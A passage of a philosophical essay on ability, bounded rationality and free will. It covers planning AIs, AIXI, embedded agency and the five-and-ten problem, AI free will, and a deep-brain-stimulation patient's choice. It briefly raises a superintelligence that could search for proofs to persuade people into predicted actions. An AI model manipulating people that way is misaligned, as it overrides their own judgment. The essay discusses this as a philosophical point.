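Nora would say that she could dial any number, but not that she could open the safe this afternoon. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) offers an explanation of what people mean by "could" in such cases. He starts with some of the earliest AI programs, which made plans. A programmer gave each program a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions that turned one state into another.

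One method, forward chaining, works like this:

1. The program begins with the starting state and labels it reachable.
2. It treats every available action as something it can do, since otherwise it would have nothing to search through.
3. If an action leads from a reachable state to a new state, it labels the new state reachable too.
4. It repeats this until the goal has the label, and then it has a plan.

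Yudkowsky thinks that human brains do something similar without our noticing, and that our sense of being able to do something is what the label feels like from the inside. "I could reach X" is short for "I could reach X by doing Y, if I wanted to". All million settings of the dial are reachable for Nora. So is an open safe in 58 days, because trying every combination in order would get her there. An open safe this afternoon isn't reachable, because she has found no action that leads to it.

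This sense of "could" is compatible with determinism. *Possibility and Could-ness* describes a man who could jump off a cliff if he wanted to, but whose brain works so that he will never want to. It is physically impossible that he will jump, but his planning still has to treat jumping as available in order to work out what would follow and reject it. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2002) described a similar model, in which a deterministic mechanism chooses between actions it has first generated using a non-deterministic theory. He thought the sensation of free will arises because we can observe this earlier stage in ourselves.

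Yudkowsky's account is a version of the conditional reading of ability, so it has the same trouble with Luke, whose agoraphobia prevents him from choosing to go out. It is better at explaining why Luke might feel that he could go out than at showing that he can.

The account does explain how knowledge can increase what people are able to do. Yudkowsky gives a puzzle about covering one of three boards with dominoes. If you colour the squares in two alternating colours, every domino covers one square of each colour, so you can't cover a board with unequal numbers of the two. This rules out two of the boards before you place any dominoes. Nora could similarly shorten her search if she learned that her father set all his locks to dates, with the day first, then the month and the last two digits of the year. That leaves at most 31 × 12 × 100 combinations, or 37,200, which she could try in a little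 over two days. She could then open the safe by the end of the week, even though the lock and her fingers had not changed.

Several people objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. One, signing as "poke", said that this kind of possibility was a product of ignorance, and that we might as well say Mars could be anywhere in its orbit if it wanted to be. The comparison doesn't work, because nothing in Mars considers different positions and picks one for its consequences. Another, signing as Scott Aaronson, raised the more serious difficulty that people's actual searches may never list many of the things they could do. The combination might be on a piece of tape behind the safe, where Nora may never think to look. It isn't clear whether Yudkowsky should say that she could find it.

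Yudkowsky also claimed that possibility is in the mind and not in the world. He asked what physical difference there could be between a table with three apples that could have had four and one that couldn't. Tom McCabe answered that someone might have wired the second table to a pressure-sensitive detonator. The lock supports McCabe's point. 31-7-64 would release the bolt because of the shape of some metal wheels, even if nobody had ever thought about that number. Nora needs the bolt to respond to her dialling, and she needs to know which numbers release it. Freedom as control, defined only by counterfactual dependence, includes only the first requirement.

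### How long to think

Nora may also fail to open the safe even if she has all the information she needs. Her parents married on 31 July 1964. She has seen the date under their wedding photograph since she was a child, and she knows her father set his locks to dates that mattered to him. But she has never considered the two facts together.

*Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak 1983) explains such lapses by the difference between short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory holds about six meaningful items, and people can draw conclusions only from beliefs that are active there. They store the rest in something like a filing system. For at least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds caused clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot meant bacteria weren't growing there. But they didn't consider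 that moulds might release something that stopped bacteria from growing. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under laboratory contamination and the second under microbiological theory.

Cherniak argues that we should expect only minimal rationality of people. A minimally rational agent makes some but not all of the useful inferences from her beliefs, and removes some but not all of the contradictions among them. If we required more, we would have to say that the microbiologists didn't believe one of the two facts, which is clearly false.

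Checking everything isn't a realistic alternative. A truth table can test whether a set of beliefs is consistent, but it needs a line for every combination of true and false, so each new independent proposition doubles the number of lines. In later work, Cherniak imagined a computer that could check a line in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had run for twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe, it still couldn't have finished the table for 138 independent propositions, which has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines. Other methods are much quicker for many sets of beliefs, but nobody has found one that is quick for all of them.

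Satisficing, Simon's method for the house-seller, lets people act without comparing every option. Nora's city has forty locksmiths. She decides to accept the first price of £160 or less and rings them in turn. She hires the third, who asks for £150. One of the remaining thirty-seven might have charged £110, but she would have had to spend the afternoon on the phone to find out.

A more exact rule is to stop thinking when the expected gain from further thought falls below its cost. Suppose Nora values her time at £12 an hour. She can cancel the locksmith without charge, so if she works out the combination before he comes, she will save £150. She sits down to remember which numbers her father liked, and estimates her chances as follows, assuming each time that she hasn't succeeded yet:

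| Period of thought | Chance of finding the combination | Expected saving | Cost of her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten minutes | 10% | £15.00 | £2.00 |
| Second ten minutes | 4% | £6.00 | £2.00 |
| Third ten minutes | 1% | £1.50 | £2.00 |

She should think for twenty minutes and then stop. She shouldn't dial at random, because a blind guess takes five seconds, which costs her about 1.7 pence, and saves her only 0.015 pence on average (£150 divided by a million).

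The rule can make people stop too early if they apply it one step at a time. If Nora needs ten minutes to find her father's diaries and another ten to read them, the first ten minutes gain her nothing by themselves. She has to consider the two steps together, and working out which steps belong together takes more thought.

This leads to a regress. Nora could improve the percentages in the table by thinking longer about her father's habits and her own memory. To decide how long to spend on that, she would have to estimate how much the improvement would help her. She could improve that estimate as well, and so on. If she had to finish each calculation before starting the one that depends on it, she would never get as far as thinking about the safe.

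The regress arises only if we assume that a decision to stop thinking is sensible only when the person has already calculated that she should stop. We can reject this assumption. Nora may stop after twenty minutes because that is roughly how long she usually gives such problems. If the habit has served her well, it is a good one, even if she never calculated that it was. Similarly, a designer can ask which program would do best on a given computer, an approach known as bounded optimality, without making the program answer that question before every decision. Satisficing also avoids the regress in practice. We can ask why Nora settled on £160 instead of £170, but she doesn't have to answer before she makes her first call.

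So Nora's thinking relies in the end on some habits she didn't choose by thinking. Strawson would count this against her being ultimately responsible for what she decides. But having unchosen habits is no worse for her than having unchosen values, and anyone who accepts that Judith's generosity was her own can accept that Nora's decision to stop is hers.

With unlimited, instant computation, Nora would not have to decide when to stop thinking. She could also compare all her beliefs, and would soon try the date of her parents' wedding. But if her father had picked the numbers by rolling dice, she could not work them out by any amount of thinking. She would need a new fact, such as the number on the slip.

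### Whether inability is unfreedom

Nora can't open the safe this afternoon, but that doesn't mean she is unfree. Isaiah Berlin held that people lack political liberty only when other people prevent them from doing something they could otherwise do. Someone who can't jump ten feet into the air is unable to do it, but not politically unfree. On Berlin's view, Nora has lost liberty if her brother changed the combination to keep her out, but not if her father forgot to tell her what it was.

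Amartya Sen and Philippe Van Parijs use a broader idea of freedom. Sen is concerned with people's real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could eat more, and for Sen this makes her freer even if nobody is keeping food from the second. Van Parijs distinguishes formal freedom, which requires only secure rights, from real freedom, which also requires the means to do what one might want, and he uses this distinction to argue for an unconditional basic income. On either view, Nora is less free if she can't afford the locksmith, whatever the reason.

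Poverty is a complicated test of this disagreement, because Berlin allowed that it could count as a loss of liberty if human arrangements had caused it. The forgotten combination is a simpler test, since nobody arranged for Nora not to know it and nobody is withholding it. Berlin must say that the locksmith makes her more able but no freer when he opens the safe. Sen and Van Parijs can say that he makes her freer, because she can now get the deeds, sell the shop and move away.

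This is partly a disagreement about a word, but people also appeal to freedom to say what they owe each other. A government that wants its citizens to be free has to stop them from interfering with one another. If ignorance and poverty take away freedom, and not only interference, it also has a reason to pay for schools.

Berlin's view makes it easier to explain how a finite mind can be free. If every inability were a lack of freedom, only an all-powerful being would be completely free, and it would be easy to conclude that nobody else is free at all. Berlin rejects the premise, because having limits isn't the same as having someone in your way. Sen and Van Parijs don't reject it, so they have to reply that freedom comes in degrees and that nobody needs all of it. McCarthy (2000) likewise thought that some agents have more free will than others. Treating freedom as a matter of degree requires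 a way to compare amounts of it, which is harder when a device changes what a patient wants as well as what he can do.

The broader view seems closer to what people care about in freedom as control. Nora wants to be able to open the safe when she decides to, and she can't, whether she lacks the number because of her father's forgetfulness or her brother's spite. Berlin's view better explains why the cause matters to whether she has a complaint against anyone. Neither obstacle makes her any less the source of her decision to call a locksmith.

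A harder case for Berlin is one in which Nora's brother knows the combination and doesn't tell her. If his silence counts as interference, then people interfere with one another constantly, because nearly everyone knows something that would be useful to somebody else. If it doesn't count, he can keep her out as effectively by staying silent as by changing the lock, without making her any less free.

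## AIXI, an agent with unlimited computation, and agents inside their world

Nora needed time to think because her mind is slow and holds only a few things at once. AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has neither limit. Before each action, it considers every plan it could follow in every world that a computer program could simulate. If limited computation is what keeps finite minds from being free, AIXI should be much freer than we are.

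### The formula

AIXI and its environment take turns, which Hutter calls cycles. In each cycle AIXI acts, and the environment sends back an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as it can. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole model in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

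- *k* is the present cycle and *m* is the last one in AIXI's lifetime.
- *a*ₖ, *o*ₖ and *r*ₖ are the action, observation and reward in cycle *k*.
- *q* is a program that might be running the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits.
- *U* is a universal computer. It runs *q* on AIXI's actions and prints the observations and rewards that result.
- The last sum covers every program that would produce exactly this series of observations and rewards. Each counts for 2 to the power of −ℓ(*q*), so an extra bit halves a program's weight.
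- The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the end.
- Each of the other sums averages over what the environment might send back, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. "Arg max" is the action that gives the highest result, and ":=" means "is defined as".

The sums and maxima alternate because AIXI will see what each action brings before it chooses the next.

### Two levers

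Suppose AIXI can pull a left lever or a right lever, and only two programs could be running the machine. (The real formula includes infinitely many, and real programs are much longer.)

| | Length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| Program B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 3 |

A has four times the weight of B, so AIXI in effect gives A a probability of 80 per cent and B 20 per cent. With a single pull, the left lever earns 1 and the right lever earns 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, on average, so AIXI pulls left.

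With three pulls, AIXI pulls the right lever first. If A is running, it gets nothing, rules out B, and earns 2 from two pulls of the left lever. If B is running, it gets 3, rules out A, and pulls right twice more for a total of 9. The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9, or 3.4. Pulling left every time would earn 3, and so would waiting until the second pull to try the right lever, on average.

AIXI experiments without needing a separate rule for it. It gives up a likely point on the first pull because what it learns is worth more over the next two pulls.

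### What AIXI still lacks

The environment does nothing until AIXI has acted, however much calculation that takes. So AIXI has no limit on computation and nothing like Ruth's Friday deadline. Its lifetime limits only how many times it acts.

AIXI still learns only from what it observes. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) discusses a message encrypted using the product of two large prime numbers. AIXI could decrypt it, because the product is public and factoring it takes only calculation. But, like Nora, AIXI could not calculate a combination picked by rolling dice.

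Ignorance could even be fatal to such an agent. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stops for good. If it starts with no knowledge of the world, it has too little time to learn to recharge itself. It needs some built-in abilities or a protected early period, as animals do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound of a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments. However, the agent with the best average can still fail in a particular environment.

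AIXI's power has limits too, since it can only take the actions available to it. It also didn't choose what counts as a reward or which universal computer *U* it uses. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes, AIXI's initial weights depend on *U*, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. AIXI is therefore no closer than Judith to having made its own character, and Strawson's argument applies to both.

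### Why nobody can build it

To use the formula, a computer would have to find every program that fits AIXI's history. Some programs run forever without printing the next observation, and because of the halting problem, no method can identify all of them. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could keep revising its answer and would eventually settle on the right action, but nobody could tell when it had done so. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, add that finding the exact best action, rather than one very close to it, may be harder still.

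Hutter also designed AIXItl, which a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle:

1. Before its first action, AIXItl goes through every possible proof of a certain length. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their future reward.
2. In each cycle, it runs all these programs. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of the reward.
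3. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

The proofs prevent AIXItl from choosing a bad program just because it prints an enormous estimate. AIXItl is therefore at least as good, by Hutter's measure, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

Each cycle takes on the order of 2ˡ × *t* steps. If *l* is 100 bits, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word, there could be about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs to run. At a millionth of a second each, one action would take about forty quadrillion years. Checking the proofs beforehand would normally take even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

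Cruder approximations do work. By 2012, one had learned tic-tac-toe and Pac-Man by trial and error, without anyone giving it the rules.

### The player and the game

The environment can affect AIXI's thinking only through what AIXI perceives, another advantage that no amount of computing power would give a real machine. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two machines that share only a tape for actions and a tape for perceptions, and their working memories are "mutually inaccessible".

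*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates what this leaves out with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change and is smaller than it, so she can't store a complete model of it. She is also made of the same materials as everything else, so the world can damage or alter her. AIXI is like Alexei, while an agent in Emmy's position is called an embedded agent.

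If AIXI controlled a robot, it could learn that falling off roofs leads to low rewards, and Hutter expects such a robot to look after itself for this reason. But AIXI considers only computable environments, and none of them contains AIXI, because AIXI isn't computable. It therefore can't represent a fall that destroys AIXI itself. The closest it can come is an environment in which its reward stays at zero whatever it does.

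AIXI has the same difficulty with other agents like itself. An environment that contains a second AIXI isn't computable either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the true environment is then missing from the hypotheses AIXI considers, so proofs of good performance that assume it is included no longer apply.

Alexei's decision space is easy to define because his options are the buttons on the controller, but Emmy's is harder. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots that run the same program and have had the same experiences. If one decides to turn left, so will the other. Whether Emmy controls one robot or both depends on where she draws the boundary around herself.

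AIXI comes fairly close to meeting Spinoza's requirement that a free thing act from its own nature alone. It depends on its environment for information and rewards, but nothing in the environment can change the rule it uses to choose actions. However, AIXI has this independence only because the model assumes it. Any machine we build will be part of the world, so people will be able to switch it off.

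### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Being inside the world can spoil even a very easy choice. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant give this choice to a program that has access to its own code and to the code of its tiny universe. It reasons by proof:

1. It spends some time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes $5 it gets *x*, and if it takes $10 it gets *y*".
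2. If it finds a proof in which *x* is more than *y*, it takes $5.
3. Otherwise, it takes $10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it takes $5. We would expect it to end up with $10, since it receives whichever amount it chooses.

The trouble comes from the meaning of "if" in logic, where "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So if Ruth never moved to Oslo, the sentence "if Ruth moved to Oslo, she grew wings" counts as true.

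Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". Löb's theorem, published in 1955, applies to systems of proof that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that S would be true if S were provable, then it can prove S. The agent's mistake follows in seven steps:

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then the agent will find the proof and take $5, because $5 is more than $0.
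3. It will get $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It won't take $10, so the second half is true as well, for the same reason as the sentence about Ruth's wings.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's own system can prove this by going through steps 1 to 4.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
7. The agent finds this proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it contains no logical error. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, but the proof holds only because the agent takes the $5.

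They admit that they set up the example to favour this result, because the agent takes $10 only if it finds no proof for $5. But if it took whichever bill came out better in the first proof it found, its choice would depend on the order in which it searched. Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it will take $5 assigns zero probability to taking $10, so it has to divide zero by zero to calculate what it should expect if it takes $10.

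The agent controls how much money it gets, since it would have had $10 if it had taken $10, but it can't see this because of how it reasons. Nora could have opened her safe with more information, but this agent already has the complete code. More computation makes things worse, because an agent that stopped searching sooner would have missed the spurious proof and taken $10. So unlimited computation wouldn't help an embedded agent that reasons this way.

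### The chicken rule

One remedy is to prevent the agent from proving what it will do. An agent that follows the "chicken rule" first looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. According to a reply posted under *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, this keeps the proof-generating system from deriving too much about the agent's decision too early.

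Suppose the agent proved that it wouldn't take $10. It would then take $10, so it would have proved something false. If its proof system proves only true sentences, the agent will never find such a proof, so it will never have to take $10 for that reason.

The rule also blocks the spurious proof. The agent can easily prove that if it takes $10 it gets $10, because the code of its universe guarantees this. If it could also prove S, it could prove that taking $10 would bring both $10 and $0, which is impossible, and therefore that it won't take $10. The rule prevents it from proving this, as long as its search for such proofs is long enough to include this last step. The agent therefore never proves S, and it takes the $10.

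The agent keeps both options open by not knowing which one it will choose. It only has to be ready to reverse a prediction about itself, whereas the contrary program *R* actually reversed one.

The chicken rule can be dangerous if the agent's logic has a flaw, because an agent that wrongly proved it would never step off a roof would have to step off. People don't seem to need such a rule, since they can be sure they won't step off a roof and still understand what would happen if they did. So ignorance about one's own choice is a useful safeguard for a program that uses the "if" of formal logic, but it isn't a general requirement for having options. Demski and Garrabrant list as an open problem how an agent should reason about an action that it can prove it won't take.

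*Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* applies a similar idea to people. If a superintelligence showed you a proof that you were about to do something, you could do something else, and the proof would be wrong. The proof could be the reason for your action only if you deferred to such proofs. A critic replied that the superintelligence could look for a proof that would persuade you to do what it predicted. This seems possible for many people, who may find what they are shown harder to ignore than they expect.

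### Putting AIXI inside its world

Researchers have proposed several embedded versions of AIXI. Reflective AIXI uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. The agent is then no more powerful than the environments it considers, so those environments can include agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a computer could approximate it better and better over time. Another version, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about both its environment and its own behaviour.

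Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and modeled the agent as just a group of bits in the universe's memory. Their model seems to include every problem of being embedded, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

Their own version, joint AIXI, treats actions and perceptions as a single sequence to be explained by the same rules, so the agent's own actions become evidence. When AIXI pulled the left lever in the earlier example, it learned nothing, because both programs gave a reward of 1. Joint AIXI would give more weight to whichever hypothesis had better predicted that it would pull left.

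This can stop joint AIXI from learning very simple rules. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, as its reward. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule. No computer could produce these sequences, and joint AIXI might never choose them, so it is unclear how much the failure matters in practice. They also prove that if joint AIXI rescales its predictions so that the probabilities add up to one, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes.

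Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter call its main limitation. Putting an agent inside its world doesn't by itself explain how the agent should choose when thinking takes time.

### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard for agents with limited computation, called bounded optimality. Instead of asking which action is best, we ask which program is best for a particular machine in a particular environment. In simplified notation, this program is

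$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in P_M} V(M, p, E)$$

Here *M* is the machine, *P* with the subscript *M* is the set of programs it can run, and *E* is the environment. *V* measures how well the machine does on average in that environment when it runs program *p*.

Suppose a machine sorts parcels that arrive on a belt every two seconds, and only two programs can run on it. The careful program always finds the right bin but needs six seconds, so it sorts one parcel in three and misses the rest. The quick program needs one second and puts 90 per cent of the parcels in the right bin, so it is bounded-optimal on this machine. On a machine six times as fast, the careful program would need one second per parcel and would be the better choice.

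Compared with an agent that calculates everything instantly, the quick program gets one parcel in ten wrong. By Russell and Subramanian's standard, it does as well as any program can on its machine. *V* already accounts for the time spent thinking, because parcels keep arriving while the program runs. The machine's limits therefore help determine what counts as choosing well, and satisficing can be part of the best program.

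A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best. A finite agent can therefore meet this standard fully. AIXItl doesn't meet it, because it may take about 2ˡ times as long as the programs it is compared with.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks finite minds are unfree because they choose less well than an ideal reasoner. It doesn't help with sourcehood, since a bounded-optimal agent may have had no say in which program it runs. The standard also suits a designer better than the agent. A designer outside the five-and-ten problem can see that a program that takes $10 does better than one that takes $5. An agent that had to compare the two programs while running one of them would be in Emmy's position.

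### Whether a system that chooses has options

Decision theory describes an agent in terms of its options and how it chooses among them. Some philosophers argue that if this description is true of an AI system, the system has the kind of options that free will requires.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will*, the philosopher John Maier defines free will as regularly facing several options and really choosing among them. A dolphin that can take several routes to the same place has free will in this sense, but a rock rolling downhill doesn't. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and go, seems to consider many moves and choose one. Maier thinks we should accept this appearance unless there is a good argument against it. One objection is that programmers determined what AlphaZero does. He answers that they did so only in a sense so broad that our brains might count as programmed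 too.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List (2024) sets three conditions for free will. The system must act on something like beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives, and those beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. When political scientists explain why someone voted for a party, they assume that she could have voted for another and that she chose based on her preferences. If the best explanation of an AI system's behavior makes the same kind of assumptions, List thinks we have good reason to believe that the system has alternatives too.

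List doesn't think deterministic code rules out an agent having more than one possible action. Suppose we describe a route planner as wanting the fastest way to the airport and believing that two roads are equally quick. Many exact states of its memory fit this description. Some lead it to choose the first road and others the second, so both choices are possible at that level of description, even though each exact state allows only one.

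Frank Martela has applied List's conditions to language models with added memory and planning. In his abstract, reproduced by Neuroscience News, he says they have "functional" free will.

The main objection is that a description can be useful without being true. We can describe a thermostat as wanting a warmer room, but few people would call it free. Maier accepts that usefulness isn't enough. List replies that we should attribute free will only when treating something as an agent explains it better than the alternatives do. We can explain a thermostat or a simple chess computer well without mentioning choice, but we can't do the same for people, or perhaps for very complex AI systems.

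But what we can explain depends partly on how clever we are. An observer with AIXI's computing power could explain every action without mentioning choices, but this shouldn't take away anyone's alternatives, any more than a faster computer should take away Farid's freedom. List can reply that our explanations are only evidence of alternatives and don't create them. He also thinks that descriptions of the smallest parts are too detailed to show what an action depends on. The observer might know every electrical charge in a computer and still not have identified which goal would have changed the computer's choice if it had been different.

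AIXI is a difficult case for List's test. A short formula explains everything it does, so we might not need to treat it as an agent, but that formula describes AIXI comparing every available action and picking the best. List allows that a rule may still involve choice if it refers to what the system is trying to maximise. If that is right, AIXI has alternatives even for an observer who could calculate its every move.

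## A patient whose brain stimulator changes what he can do and want

AIXI's limits never change, but a person's can, and doctors sometimes change them deliberately. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes in the brain and connects them to a battery-powered stimulator in the chest. Doctors can then adjust the stimulator or switch it off through the skin. Some hospitals now treat the procedure as standard care for advanced Parkinson's disease, because it can relieve the tremor and stiffness that stop patients from moving as they want to. In one Dutch patient, it also changed what he wanted and how well he could judge.

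### Two ways to live

The psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and three colleagues described the 62-year-old patient in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). For three years he had lived with electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that affects movement. The stimulation had made him manic. He had delusions of grandeur, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. His doctors considered him mentally incompetent.

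When they adjusted the stimulator, his mood became normal and his insight and judgment returned. But his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed, and no setting kept his mind clear while controlling those symptoms. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, add that the range between the two states had narrowed as his disease progressed.

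He could live in a nursing home, severely disabled but mentally well, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks fairly well. When he was not receiving stimulation, his doctors considered him competent to decide, and he chose the ward. He entered the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal order, as he wished.

Most patients don't face anything like this. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (2024) lists mania among the more common psychiatric disorders that follow the operation. But *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that in most before-and-after studies, patients had fewer impulse-control disorders once they had the stimulator. The stimulation may not be the only reason, since patients often take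 less dopamine medication after surgery, and some of those drugs cause compulsive behaviour.

### Which limits moved

The stimulator gave the man more control over his body but took away much of his ability to reason about how to use it. He presumably still knew what money was and roughly how much he had, but he could no longer work out sensibly what would follow from spending it. That loss is closer to a limit on computation than to a missing fact.

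His choice also meant that a legal order kept him in hospital, whereas in the nursing home his disease would have kept him in bed. In Berlin's terms, he exchanged an inability for a loss of liberty, because other people were now restricting him, although at his own request.

The limit on origin is harder to assess. Judith needed a winter to become a little more generous, but this man could choose between two different temperaments. That is about as close as anyone has come to choosing a character, but it still doesn't meet Strawson's requirement, because the man hadn't chosen the values that guided his choice. He had those values without stimulation, and they included his hatred of lying in bed.

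If an outside cause is enough to make a desire not his own, then his manic desires weren't his, because they came from a machine, but neither were his desires without stimulation. Those came partly from a brain that Parkinson's disease had damaged, and he hadn't asked for the disease, whereas he had agreed to the electrodes.

Frankfurt's test of satisfaction also works poorly here. A man with delusions of grandeur may be entirely satisfied with his desires, while the same man in bed, accepting mania so that he can walk, would be much less wholehearted. Wolf's requirement of sanity gives a more believable answer, since the manic man had lost some of his ability to see his situation as it was.

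### Who had the authority to choose

The doctors asked the man for his decision while his mind was clear. Walter Glannon points out in *Stimulating brains, altering minds* (2009) that the man made an autonomous decision that would immediately end his ability to make autonomous decisions, including any decision to stop the treatment.

Glannon compares this with an advance directive, in which someone who expects to develop dementia says what treatment she will want later. The cases differ in two important ways. Dementia takes away her capacity gradually and permanently, while this man would lose his at once but could get it back whenever somebody turned the stimulator down. He also accepted the mania only as an unwanted side effect of the stimulation that let him move.

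One could doubt that he was competent even without stimulation, since a man who has just found himself bedridden may be desperate. Glannon replies that neither desperation nor mild depression prevents someone from understanding what he is choosing. People differ in how they weigh a clear mind against relief from illness. Freud had painful mouth cancer for years and refused anything stronger than aspirin until near the end, because he wanted to think clearly. The Dutch patient preferred to be able to move, and it would be hard to show that either man was irrational.

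Felicitas Kraemer suggested instead in 2013 that the man may have felt more like himself when he was manic, and chose the stimulation because life without it seemed alien to him. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that this is speculation, because no testimony from the patient supports it. Richter is right about the evidence, but the lack of testimony makes it difficult to be sure of any account of the man's motives, including Glannon's view that he simply found immobility worse.

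A more radical worry is that the manic man was a different person, so that one person chose and another lived with the result. Glannon treats this as a serious question about narrative identity, meaning the experiences and traits that make up someone's life story. He answers that the manic man could probably still remember being unable to move and could enjoy the relief. Leentjens and colleagues add that divorce or the death of a partner also changes people's narrative identity, yet nobody concludes that a widow is a different person. If the manic man was someone else, the patient's choice would also make no sense, because he would have arranged for a stranger to go to a psychiatric ward and gained nothing himself.

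The patient is better described as one man who could judge well in only one of his two states. The doctors could then rely on what he said in that state without deciding that it showed his true self. They would have had the same reason to prefer his clear-headed answer if he had been naturally manic and the stimulator had calmed him.

The arrangement still gives a great deal of power to a decision he made at one moment of his life. Glannon thinks the doctors should have offered to stop the stimulation from time to time and ask him again, unless he had competently refused this in advance. I think this is the most important safeguard, because the manic man can't reconsider the decision by himself. He needs other people to be willing to turn the device down, perhaps over his protests.

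### How much control patients want

Parkinson's patients normally can't adjust the settings of their own stimulators, though they can turn them on and off. Leentjens and colleagues note that this gives them less control than patients who take pills, who can always skip a dose. In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) report that patients wanted less control of their stimulators, although the researchers had expected them to want more.

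Fifty-two people with Parkinson's disease gave interviews before surgery, and most of them did so again three and six months afterwards. Each time, they rated from 0 to 10 how much control they had over their lives and how much they wanted over the stimulator's settings. Ratings of control over life rose significantly, while the wish to control the settings fell. Patients whose sense of control over life rose more tended to lose more of their wish to control the device, although the correlation was modest (−0.31).

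The interviews suggest why. Among the 39 patients with complete recordings, 54 per cent gave reasons before surgery for wanting no control over the settings, and 77 per cent did so six months after it. They trusted the team, were afraid of harming themselves or breaking the stimulator, or didn't want the responsibility. A patient could give reasons both for and against having control, so these figures don't divide the patients into two separate groups. The study also had no comparison group, and some patients may have stopped wanting to change the settings because the settings were already good. Still, the results count against the idea that depending on a device and the people who program it must make someone feel less in control.

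Adaptive stimulators adjust themselves to the patient's brain activity. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025) compared two weeks of adaptive stimulation with two weeks of constant stimulation in eight patients. Well-being improved across the group, though clearly in only three individual patients, and six chose to stay on the adaptive setting. All eight knew which kind they were getting. Because the study measured symptoms and well-being, its results don't show whether the patients felt that their actions were more or less their own.

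Richter discusses a fictional patient called Cora, whose adaptive stimulator treats depression automatically. At a friend's funeral it might detect low mood and lift it, because it records her brain activity but not where she is. Richter thinks people can safely leave such adjustments to a device as long as they can understand, question and interrupt what it does. Cora could perhaps do that, but the Dutch patient could not once he had lost his judgment.

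Brain-computer interfaces work in the other direction, turning brain activity into commands. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025), seven people used a headset that reads signals through the scalp. All seven felt they had only partial or low control, and some gave the computer part of the credit. Implants may give a stronger sense of control. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025) reports experiments with one paralysed person whose implant moved his own hand by stimulating the muscles. Cells in his motor cortex fired at about the moment he felt the intention to move, and he experienced his intentions and movements as closer together in time than they were. Psychologists often treat this effect as a sign that someone feels responsible for an action, but a single participant is weak evidence about other people.

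Evidence of this kind is scarce across the field. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) covers 77 publications, of which 65 were reviews or opinion pieces, ten were interview studies and only two contained original quantitative data.

### Otto's notebook

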